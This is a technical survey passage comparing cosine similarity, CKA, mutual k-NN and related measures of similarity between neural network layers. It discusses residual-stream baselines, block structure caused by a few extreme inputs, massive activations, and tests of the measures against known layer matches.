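Chance similarity raises mutual k-NN scores much less than CKA scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the average mutual k-NN score for unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.01. With one neighbour and four inputs, it is a third, so the overlaps of 0 and 1 in the example would be weak evidence if they came from real data. Procrustes distance is closer to CKA because its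 chance level depends on $p/n$.

For any measure, Gröger and colleagues recommend repeatedly shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the score to see what chance alone produces. They set scores below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect score is still 1. Two layers of the same residual stream will nearly always score higher than the shuffled data, so here this check is little help in judging whether they are related. It is still useful for a heatmap because it shows where the bottom of the scale lies.

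They also warn about picking out the best match. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and it rises with the number of pairs searched. They discuss this for comparisons between two models, but it also applies within one model, where a 32-layer heatmap contains 496 pairs of different layers. They recommend repeating the search on the shuffled data and comparing the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle.

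## Cosine similarity against CKA across all pairs of layers

Each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream, which raises both the cosine similarity and the linear CKA between layers, but by different amounts. Either heatmap is easier to interpret if we know what values the measure would give for a network in which no layer repeats another.

### What addition alone produces

Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds an update of length 1, at right angles to all the other updates. Write $s_l$ for the stream after layer $l$. By Pythagoras its length is $\sqrt{l}$. After a later layer $m$, the stream still contains those $l$ updates plus $m-l$ new ones, so the inner product of $s_l$ and $s_m$ is $l$ and

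$$\cos(s_l, s_m) = \frac{l}{\sqrt{l}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}$$

As calculated earlier, the CKA between the same two layers is $l/m$ if all updates have the same spread across inputs. CKA is therefore the square of the cosine similarity in this idealised network.

| Layers compared | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 31 and 32 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 24 and 32 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
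| 8 and 32 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

In a 32-layer network with no repetition between layers, the cosine averages 0.95 and the CKA 0.90 over the 31 neighbouring pairs, so a cosine of 0.95 between neighbours is not by itself evidence of redundancy. The fine-tuning study that labelled some late layers "idle" cited neighbouring cosines above 0.95 between layers 23 and 28, but simply adding each layer's output to the stream gives about 0.98 at that depth. A layer there with a cosine of 0.96 would change the stream's direction more than a typical layer at that depth in a network with no repetition.

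Real updates differ in length. If they are still orthogonal and have the same pattern of spread, the cosine between two layers equals the stream's length at the earlier layer divided by its length at the later one, and CKA equals the square of that ratio. Growth in length therefore lowers both measures. When the stream doubles in length between two layers, the cosine is 0.5 and the CKA is 0.25.

Adding the same vector to every representation changes the cosine but not the CKA, as in the four-point example. If the stream carries a constant vector from the start, and its length equals that of all 32 updates summed, the cosine between layers 16 and 32 rises from 0.71 to 0.87, while the CKA stays at 0.50.

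### Where the measures agree

Jiang and colleagues argued early on that cosine similarity is good enough for transformers. In their two DeiT-S image classifiers, each layer's similarity to the last layer followed much the same curve under both measures. Because CKA ignores rotation and cosine similarity does not, they inferred that the layers differ by little or no rotation, which they attributed to the residual connections. They also subtracted the mean over all inputs before computing cosine similarity, which removed any shared offset.

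The inference about rotation seems reasonable, but similar curves are weak evidence that the two measures are interchangeable, because addition alone makes both rise toward the last layer.

To explain the rise, Jiang and colleagues make a "geodesic curve assumption": a network trained with weight decay moves the whole set of vectors from its first arrangement to its last along the route that minimizes the squared distance travelled. On such a route each vector travels in a straight line, so its angle to its endpoint shrinks at every step. They prove from this that, for layers $l_1 < l_2 < l_3$, the cosine between $l_1$ and $l_3$ is smaller than the cosine between $l_2$ and $l_3$. They note that real networks may satisfy the assumption only approximately.

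The orthogonal network has the same ordering even though its path turns through a right angle at every layer, so a steady rise in similarity doesn't show that the path is straight. Dividing the straight-line distance between the first and last states by the length of the path between them is a more direct check. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and 0.18 for 32 layers of equal orthogonal updates. Gahtan and colleagues computed it for language models and found a correlation of 0.65 with their CKA-based effective depth per layer, so the two quantities are only partly related.

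Cosine similarity and CKA agree closely for neighbouring layers in language models too. Gahtan and colleagues averaged each measure over all the neighbouring pairs in a model, and the two averages had a correlation above 0.97 across models. The measures therefore agree on which models have the most similar neighbouring layers, but they could still disagree about which layers within one model are the most similar.

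### The average over the whole grid

Effective depth is the inverse of the average cell in the CKA heatmap, so it also depends on the similarity between distant layers. In the main experiment by Gahtan and colleagues, effective depth was below the baseline for addition alone by 32–44% in the Qwen3.5 models, 40–41% in the OLMo-2 models, 23–28% in the Pythia models, and 21–24% in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

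The original baseline assumes equal updates. Using the measured update sizes instead raises the baseline for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.94 to about 2.5, further from the measured 1.48. Also including the measured similarity between updates lowers it to about 1.06, so a calculation that uses only the updates' sizes and average similarities gives too low a value.

Gahtan and colleagues tested the role of addition more directly in a small 12-layer language model by multiplying the residual stream by a factor before each sublayer added its output. A factor of 0.75 raised the updates from 0.32 to 0.82 of the stream's length, but effective depth per layer barely changed (0.094 to 0.092), so high CKA apparently does not require small updates. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 made the layers less alike, but those models learned little more than how often each character occurs.

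CKA's bias also affects effective depth. With 32 independent random layers, 10,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, the average CKA between neighbouring layers was 0.093, which matches the floor of $p/(n+p+1)$ given earlier. Effective depth was about 8 instead of 32.

Gahtan and colleagues checked whether the choice of measure matters by repeating the calculation for seven models on text from WikiText-103, and they call the results for CKA, debiased CKA and cosine nearly identical. This is accurate for the two versions of CKA, which differ by at most 0.002 in effective depth per layer, but not for cosine. The table converts their scores back into the average cell value of each heatmap, including the diagonal, and adds the value that addition alone would give.

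| Model | Layers | Average CKA | CKA from addition alone | Average cosine | Cosine from addition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
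| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

By CKA, the layers of all seven models are more alike than addition alone would make them. By cosine similarity, the layers of all the models except Qwen3.5-9B are less alike than that. The ranking of the models by layer uniformity also changes, with OLMo-2-1B second by CKA and last by cosine similarity.

Updates that grow with depth could explain part of the shortfall in cosine similarity, since they lower it below the equal-update baseline. But such growth would also lower CKA and leave it below cosine similarity, whereas CKA is the higher of the two in every model here.

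The choice of text matters about as much as the choice of measure. Llama-3.1-8B has an average CKA of 0.68 on the educational web text used in the main experiment and 0.89 on WikiText-103.

### Blocks and groups of layers

Researchers often use a heatmap to group a network's similar layers, and a small difference in scale can affect how clear the groups look. In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) compared cosine similarity, CKA and mutual k-NN with eight neighbours on the base (12-layer) and large (24-layer) versions of two speech models, wav2vec2 and WavLM. They used one-second recordings of 35 spoken words as inputs and centred all representations.

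Cosine similarity, CKA and mutual k-NN all showed two blocks of layers. The first covered roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers, and the second usually covered the last four or five. CKA and mutual k-NN showed the blocks more distinctly than cosine, and mutual k-NN also showed detail inside them. Dorszewski and colleagues conclude from the heatmaps that CKA and mutual k-NN capture the structure more accurately, but a more distinct block is not necessarily a more accurate one. If CKA behaves roughly like a squared cosine, cosines of 0.9 within a block and 0.7 between blocks become 0.81 and 0.49, which increases the contrast from 0.20 to 0.32 without adding information. The blocks themselves have some independent support, since accuracy collapsed in three of the four models once either block was removed.

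Cosine similarity and CKA can group a language model's layers quite differently. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* applies both measures to thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. It uses 512 web texts of 128 tokens each, averages the token vectors within each text, and treats the similarities between layers as weighted links in a network. A clustering algorithm then divides the layers into half as many groups, and the compressed model keeps one layer from each group.

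For this to work, the groups should be reasonably even. The paper calls a division degenerate if one group holds more than 40% of the layers or if a measure of evenness falls below 0.70. By this rule the cosine division was degenerate in four of the thirteen models:

| Model | Layers | Largest group by cosine | Largest group by CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 58% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 54% | 29% |
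| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 50% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 46% | 27% |

The method switches to CKA for the four degenerate models. In the other nine, cosine gave slightly more even groups than CKA. After compression by half and brief retraining, perplexity in those four models averaged about 25 points worse with cosine than with CKA, while in the other nine it was about 9 points worse with CKA.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. In SmolLM3-3B, a group with 58% of the layers would contain 21 of the 36, leaving 15 layers for the other 17 groups, so either some groups were empty or a number is wrong. The paper also lists six groups that cover all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, although its method should produce 14. The large difference between the measures in these four models is probably real, but the exact shares may be wrong.

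The paper's explanation is that cosine gives too much weight to a few token positions when they carry most of the information. Its own measurements give reason to doubt this. Of the three models with reported variance across positions, Mistral-7B had by far the most concentrated variance, with 68% of it in the top 5% of positions. Yet the cosine division of Mistral-7B was not degenerate.

A shared offset is another possible explanation. The paper computes CKA on centred vectors but defines cosine on uncentred ones. A large enough offset would push most cosines close to 1, making it hard for the clustering algorithm to separate the layers. Subtracting each layer's mean before computing cosines would be an easy way to test this.

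Counts of layer pairs above a fixed threshold also need a baseline. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* counts pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 and reports that non-adjacent pairs outnumber adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times. But a 36-layer network has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 non-adjacent ones, so many more non-adjacent pairs could pass the threshold. Even if no layer repeated another, addition alone would put 32 adjacent and 87 non-adjacent pairs above it. Qwen3-4B is close to this baseline, with 32 adjacent and 114 non-adjacent pairs. SmolLM3-3B has 35 and 555, which addition alone cannot explain.

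CKA's bias could inflate these counts. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and with 512 texts the ordinary estimate would give unrelated layers a CKA of 0.87 if their variance were spread evenly. The actual value for unrelated layers must be lower, because 227 of the model's 378 pairs score below 0.8, but the bias could still push some pairs over the threshold.

### What averaging over tokens does

A shared offset matters more when researchers average many tokens into one vector. Suppose every token vector consists of the same offset of length 10 and a part of its own of length 64, unrelated to those of the other tokens. Between two layers the offset stays the same, while each token's own part changes direction, with a cosine of 0.5 between the old and the new. For a single token, the cosine between the layers is

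$$\frac{10^2 + 0.5 \times 64^2}{10^2 + 64^2} = 0.51$$

Averaging 128 such tokens leaves the offset unchanged, but the unrelated parts mostly cancel, which reduces their squared length from 4,096 to 32. The cosine between the averaged vectors is then $(100 + 16)/(100 + 32) = 0.88$. With enough texts, and if each token's own part is spread evenly over all directions, CKA would be 0.25 both before and after averaging. Tokens in a real text are related to each other, so real averages keep more of their content than this. Still, averaging alone can make two layers look much more alike by cosine.

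Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show the same mechanism in a comparison of inputs, not of layers. They derive the expected cosine between the averages of two unrelated sequences with $m$ and $n$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the squared length of a token's own part divided by the squared length of the offset. With the lengths in the example, $\rho$ is about 41. The expected cosine is then 0.02 between two unrelated tokens, but 0.96 between the averages of two unrelated 1,000-token texts.

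The test used CodeLlama-7B and 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem's score was how much more similar the other solutions were to the Python one than to each other, averaged over the middle layers. The standardised coefficient relating this score to the ratio between the shorter and the longer token count was +0.86 with cosine on averaged vectors and −0.37 with CKA. When the lengths are similar, Python therefore looks closer to the other languages under cosine but further away under CKA.

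This reversal is less clear evidence against cosine than it appears. Mitra and Kumar used averaged vectors for cosine and individual token vectors for CKA, so they changed the pooling and the measure together. The reversal is also in a difference between similarities, whereas in the similarities themselves, length explained 76% of the variation in cosine and almost none in CKA.

Another of their measures, the RV coefficient, had a coefficient of +0.51. On centred data it has the same formula as linear CKA, so the opposite signs must come from a difference in processing. Mitra and Kumar attribute the RV result to its normalisation, but CKA is normalised in the same way. The negative sign for CKA therefore deserves little weight. The strong length effect under cosine is better supported, because it also appeared in three other code models and in experiments with random vectors.

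The length problem is milder when comparing layers, because both layers process the same text and the token counts always match. But longer texts will still tend to show higher cosines between layers, so averaging over texts of different lengths will mix differences between layers with differences in length.

Averaging also discards the relations between the tokens of a text. To preserve these relations, *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree for each layer, linking each token after the first to the earlier token with the closest vector. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, connected pieces of these trees covered unbroken stretches of text most often in the middle layers. Neither cosine nor CKA can detect that pattern once the tokens have been averaged.

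Sakajo and colleagues define a measure called Cos-Struct to compare two layers. In each layer, it scales every token vector to length 1, then works up the tree to the first token, averaging each token's vector with the combined vectors of the tokens linked to it. The similarity is the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Cos-Struct is therefore still a cosine between averages, with weights that depend on the tree, and is sensitive to rotation and to shared offsets.

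The weights may cause a new problem in models with a very large vector at the first position. Other tokens would lie far from it, so only the second token, which has no alternative, would link to it. The first token would then make up half of the final average, and Cos-Struct would mostly compare the first token's direction at the two layers.

Sakajo and colleagues also compare the trees themselves by tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. This measure is closer to mutual k-NN than to CKA. It uses only each token's nearest predecessor, so rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching a layer does not change the tree. Unlike in the usual k-NN comparison, its neighbours come from within one text.

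### What separates agreement from disagreement

Of the conditions under which cosine similarity and CKA disagree, a shared offset in the representations has the clearest mechanism. After removing the offset, Jiang and colleagues found that the measures agreed, and Dorszewski and colleagues found the same two blocks under every measure. The worst disagreement over groups came from cosines computed without subtracting the mean. But nine of the thirteen models in that comparison did not have this problem, so leaving the mean in does not always matter.

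Pooling mainly makes an offset more influential. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* also tried CKA on individual tokens instead of cosine similarity on averages, which again changes both the measure and the pooling. Perplexity after compression improved for Mistral-7B (from 32.2 to 29.9) but worsened for Qwen2.5-7B (from 26.7 to 36.8) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 35.3 to 41.2). These results give no general reason to prefer individual tokens.

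Growth in the length of the residual stream vectors does not explain disagreement between cosine similarity and CKA well, because it lowers both measures in the idealised network. Very long vectors at single positions or in single texts are a separate problem, because they alone can produce blocks in a CKA heatmap.

Model family explains little, and size may matter more. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B had degenerate cosine groups, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did not. Within OLMo-2, the gap between average CKA and average cosine is 0.42 in the 1B model and 0.22 in the 13B model. Four of the seven models with at most 4 billion parameters had degenerate groups, compared with none of the six with 7 billion or more. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence because the pattern was noticed only after the fact.

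None of these conditions explains why OLMo-2-1B has an average CKA of 0.88 but an average cosine of only 0.46. An offset that stays the same across layers would raise the cosine. A few dominant directions could inflate CKA, but when Gahtan and colleagues removed the three largest principal components from each layer, the model's average CKA on web text fell only from 0.89 to 0.77. It remains plausible that the layers' mean vectors point in different directions, or that the representations rotate with depth. Centring the vectors before taking cosines would help distinguish these explanations, because it would raise the cosines in the first case and leave them low in the second.

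## Blocks of similar layers produced by a few extreme inputs

Some CKA heatmaps contain a large bright square, called the block structure, in which many consecutive layers look nearly identical. In the networks where researchers have traced its cause, a small share of the inputs produces this pattern, so it may not mean that those layers do very little.

### Blocks in wide and deep image networks

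Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found blocks of similar layers in ResNets. ResNets are convolutional image classifiers, but like transformers they add each unit's output to a running representation. The networks had 32 to 164 layers at standard width, or 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The smaller networks had no block, but one appeared as the networks became wider or deeper, mostly in the later layers.

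Whether blocks appeared depended on a network's capacity relative to its training data. With fewer training images, narrower networks also developed them. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running sum, cannot be the whole explanation, because wide networks without them developed blocks too. The upward bias of ordinary CKA is not the cause either, since the heatmaps used the unbiased HSIC estimator. Retraining a large network from a different random start produced a block again, but its representations were very different from those in the first network's block.

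### How one component decides the score

Because CKA weights principal components by their variance, a first component with nearly all the variance at both layers decides the score almost alone:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) \approx \langle u_1, v_1\rangle^2$$

This is the squared cosine between the two first components. A component can dominate with much less of the variance than this.

Suppose that 1% of the inputs have vectors five times as long as the rest, all pointing in one direction that is the same at both layers. The other 99% have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 100 other directions, and their arrangement at one layer has nothing to do with their arrangement at the other. The shared direction has a variance of about $0.01 \times 5^2 = 0.25$, and each of the others about 0.01. With enough inputs to make chance agreement negligible,

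$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + 100 \times 0.01^2} = 0.86$$

Of the four measures, only CKA makes the two layers look alike. The direction they share holds only a fifth of the variance, and 99% of the inputs are completely rearranged between them. Sample-wise cosine similarity is about 0.01 because it counts every input equally. The mean CCA correlation is also about 0.01, because only one direction in 101 matches. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.6 out of a maximum of 2.

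A single extreme input raises the CKA score through its comparison with itself, and debiasing removes that effect. A group of extreme inputs that point the same way still raises the score after debiasing, because their comparisons with each other remain.

The ResNet results fit this account well. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first principal component explained most of the variance in the layers inside a block, and that the squared cosine between different layers' first components reproduced the square in the heatmap. Removing that component from every layer nearly eliminated the block but changed little in networks without one.

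### The images behind the component

In a follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked for the images responsible for the block. When they projected each test image's vector onto the first component, most images had small projections, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. These "dominant datapoints" also had unusually long vectors, and they were the same images at different layers of the block.

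The extreme inputs for each network also looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in an identical network trained from another random start. This explains why separately trained networks all had blocks but had such different representations inside the blocks. To check that the background was responsible, the researchers filled an entire image with the colour of its top left pixel. The solid images produced even longer vectors than the originals, but only if the colour was the one that network responded to.

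The most direct test was to recompute CKA on the same trained networks without the dominant images. Excluding the top 10% of images eliminated the block in all three training runs of the 164-layer network, and in one run excluding the top 1% was enough.

### Linear and RBF kernels

Linear CKA compares inputs by their inner products, but CKA can use other functions, known as kernels. The cosine kernel divides out the vectors' lengths. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel uses the distance between two inputs:

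$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Inputs many bandwidths apart have a similarity near zero, however far apart they are.

Nguyen and colleagues compared these kernels on a small 38-layer ResNet, a version ten times as wide, and the 164-layer network, using RBF bandwidths from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance between inputs. The small network's heatmaps looked much the same under every kernel, but those of the two large networks differed between kernels, with the linear kernel producing particularly strong blocks.

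Under the linear kernel, similarities between dominant images outweigh all the others. The cosine kernel divides the images into a dominant and an ordinary group, with high similarity inside each. Under an RBF kernel, a dominant image is dissimilar to everything, even other dominant images, whose vectors point the same way but differ in length. After the researchers removed the dominant images, the large blocks disappeared under every kernel, and the kernels differed about as little as they had on the small network. So their earlier differences came mainly from how much weight each gave a minority of the images. In one batch of 128 images, that minority was 14 for the wide network and two for the deep one.

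An RBF kernel with a large bandwidth $\sigma$ gives nearly the same result as linear CKA, so it adds little as a check. At large $\sigma$, the kernel is approximately $1 - \|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring removes the constant and turns the squared distances into inner products, which leaves linear CKA. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, cite a theorem to this effect and restrict the kernel to each input's nearest neighbours instead. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, their version of this restriction removed the block of similar layers, but a simpler version still showed one in the early layers.

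Neighbour-based kernels are not better in general, however. Islam and colleagues found that their neighbour-based measure had the best average rank for image models on a benchmark that tests similarity measures in several ways, including against models' accuracy and outputs. For the language models BERT and ALBERT, ordinary CKA with an RBF kernel did clearly better.

### Deleting the layers inside a block

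A block can indicate redundant layers even if a few blue photographs produce it. Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual units one by one from the end of each stage of the network, keeping the residual connections, and found that units inside a block were largely dispensable. Deletions in the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy, which plateaued where the block was. In networks without a block, the same deletions reduced accuracy more. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors. Its accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block but barely improved inside a block.

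Layers inside the block still transformed their input nonlinearly, since their activation functions were zero about as often as those outside it. Excess capacity could plausibly lead to both dispensable layers and a dominant component. If so, the block is a sign of redundancy but doesn't measure how similar the layers are on most inputs.

A network doesn't need the dominant component to perform well. When Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty on any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.5% for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. Deleting layers from these penalised networks would show whether the penalty removed the redundancy or only stopped CKA from detecting it.

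### Very long vectors in language models

The ResNets were large for their small datasets, and the researchers left language models as an open question. Language models also have extreme inputs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as having "massive activations" if the largest entry in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in very few places. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in two dimensions of the first token's vector. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur in two dimensions, but they can appear at a full stop or a line break as well as at the first token.

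Massive activations also last through much of the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces their origin to one layer in each model, after which the residual connections carry them forward and the affected token's vector hardly changes. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes most of the massive activations in the middle layers to residual connections, but finds that those in the last layers are newly produced there. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports values that stay nearly constant through most intermediate layers and shrink at the end.

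A CKA block requires a long vector that persists over many layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) comes close to showing this connection. It proves that a sufficiently long first vector makes the matrix of a text's token vectors nearly rank one, so a single direction accounts for almost all of the matrix. In one model, measurements from layers 5 to 15 closely match this result.

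*Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) used CKA and found blocks of similar layers in the middle of several language models. The first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest. The paper interprets the block as a sign of "high functional redundancy" and protects the three outer layers from compression. Massive activations could also explain the block, since they appear early and fade at the end. They would also account for a sharp edge, which a researcher could easily mistake for a boundary between phases. But this overlap is only circumstantial evidence, and whether massive activations could produce such a block depends on what the rows of the representation matrix are.

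#### Rows for tokens and rows for texts

If each text has 128 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others, the first tokens account for about 99% of the variance when every token has its own row. CKA between any two layers that share this vector is then above 0.999, even if all the other tokens have been rearranged. Sample-wise cosine is barely affected, because the first token is one row in 128.

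The result reverses when each row is the average of one text's token vectors. Many models put the same special token at the start of every text. Because each token in these models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the first token's vector is identical in every text. If the texts are equally long, this vector adds the same offset to every average, which raises uncentred cosine but not CKA. If their lengths differ, the same large vector is divided by different token counts, which leaves a length-dependent component that centring cannot remove. If the matrix contains only the last token of each text, the first token's vector is absent.

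Not every block or high CKA score comes from a few extreme inputs. The average CKA of OLMo-2-1B stayed high after Gahtan and colleagues removed each layer's three largest components. The two blocks that Dorszewski and colleagues found in speech transformers also appeared under sample-wise cosine and mutual k-NN. Both measures average over inputs with equal weight, so a handful of recordings could hardly have produced the blocks.

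### Dominant coordinates

Cosine similarity keeps long vectors from dominating the comparison, but a single large coordinate still can. If one coordinate accounts for 90% of every vector's squared length at two layers and has the same sign at both, the cosine between the layers is 0.9 even when the other coordinates are unrelated.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in the 768-dimensional language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The paper used cosine to compare tokens within a layer, not to compare layers. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

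A large constant in one coordinate would raise all cosines without changing which tokens look most alike. To test whether the top dimensions also changed the ranking, the researchers removed them, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original values the new values explained. The table gives the results for the final layer.

| Model | One dimension removed | Three dimensions removed |
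|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |

Removing one of XLNet's 768 dimensions almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. But when Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured the KL divergence from each model's original predictions, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity in XLNet and GPT-2 had hardly any effect.

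The rogue dimensions also led researchers to a mistaken conclusion about depth. Earlier studies had found that similarities between word vectors from the last layers matched human judgements poorly, which suggested that these layers lose much of a word's meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities from the late layers then matched human judgements about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone improved the match substantially in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

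Standardising has two drawbacks when comparing layers. It works on each coordinate separately, so a layer and its rotated copy generally no longer match afterwards, which makes CKA on standardised vectors sensitive to rotation. It also gives a coordinate that is mostly noise the same variance as any other.

Extreme values sometimes matter to the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* describes massive activations as important bias terms and notes that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Leaving those tokens out of a heatmap is reasonable when comparing layers on ordinary tokens, but it does not show that the model could work without them.

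### Outliers in neighbour measures

In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) show that mutual k-NN's resistance to outliers depends on how one measures closeness, even though one strange input should affect only its own neighbours and the few inputs near it. They compared a set of vectors with a copy in which they moved 2% of the points in random directions. One test used 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, and the other 10,000 images represented by a small vision transformer. Although 98% of the points were identical, both CKA and mutual k-NN fell to nearly zero as the displacement grew. SVCCA and PWCCA declined less.

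The cause is that common implementations of mutual k-NN rank neighbours by inner product. The inner product of an input $x$ with an outlier $o$ is

$$x \cdot o = \|x\|\,\|o\|\cos\theta$$

and it grows with the outlier's length. For any input less than 90 degrees away, a long enough outlier will beat every true neighbour. It becomes a "hub" that appears in the neighbour lists of a large share of the dataset.

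A single hub can take only one place in each neighbour list, so it can ruin the score when $k = 1$ but takes up at most a tenth of each list when $k = 10$. The random-point test used ten neighbours and 20 outliers. About half of the outliers would have a positive inner product with a typical input, which is enough to fill most of its list.

With Euclidean distance, mutual k-NN scores stayed near 1 in both tests, because a very long vector is far from every other point and drops out of their nearest-neighbor lists. Soares and colleagues warn that outliers can still badly distort the score in some cases. Their own measure, the triplet similarity index, limits how much outliers can change the score. It is the share of triplets of points A, B and C for which two representations agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. If 980 of 1,000 points are unchanged, about 94% of the triplets contain no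 moved point, so the index cannot fall below 0.94 under any distance function. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 when ties are rare.

These tests put outliers in only one of the two representations, as when a massive activation is present at one layer but not the other. When two middle layers of a language model are compared, the same long vectors are usually present at both, so inner-product neighbours can make the layers look too similar instead. If the same five hubs are among an input's ten neighbours at both layers, its overlap is at least 0.5, even if its other five neighbours have all changed.

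## CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance tested against known layer relations

When two measures give conflicting results for a pair of layers, the heatmaps alone can't show which is right. Some researchers have therefore tested measures on cases where they already know, or think they know, the answer. The ranking of CKA, the CCA family and Procrustes distance changes a lot from one such test to the next.

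### Finding the same layer in a retrained network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same position. Guessing among the nine layers would be right 11% of the time.

The same test was run on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so random guessing would find the correct match about 8% of the time. The sublayers alternate between attention and feed-forward steps. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for vectors from each sublayer's output and for vectors from the residual stream after that output is added.

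| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, sublayer output | Transformer, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right, and the CCA measures were little better than chance. On the transformers, every measure was well above chance, and PWCCA was more accurate than linear CKA in both columns. Kornblith and colleagues also recorded vectors at two earlier points in each sublayer. PWCCA was more accurate at one (88.5% versus 78.6%) and CKA at the other (95.6% versus 88.9%).

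The widths of the layers probably explain much of CCA's failure on the convolutional networks. Unrelated layers have a mean squared correlation of about $p/n$, where $p$ is the width of the wider layer and $n$ is the number of images, here 50,000. If each image position counts separately, the first layer has 16,384 dimensions, so any narrower layer would score about 0.33 against it by chance. The last layer before the output has only 64 dimensions, so its chance score against its own counterpart is about 0.001. CCA therefore favours wide layers whatever they contain. In the transformers, all layers have the same width, and the 75,804 token vectors far outnumber the dimensions.

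The residual stream is the most relevant column for questions about depth, and linear CKA got more than a quarter of its matches wrong there. Neighbouring states of the stream share most of their content, so the differences that identify a layer may lie in weaker components, to which linear CKA gives little weight. An RBF kernel would help because it gives more weight to small distances between inputs, but its accuracy on the residual stream depended on the bandwidth. It was 76.2% at 0.2 times the median distance, 98.1% at 0.4 times and 90.0% at 0.8 times, and a researcher who didn't already know the correct matches would not know which bandwidth to choose.

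This test cannot evaluate sample-wise cosine similarity, because separately trained networks don't share axes. It also counts a match that is off by one layer as a complete failure, and it checks only which layer scores highest, not whether the value of a score, such as 0.9, is meaningful. Finally, the test assumes that retrained networks perform the same computations at the same depth. The high scores suggest this is mostly true of these small models.

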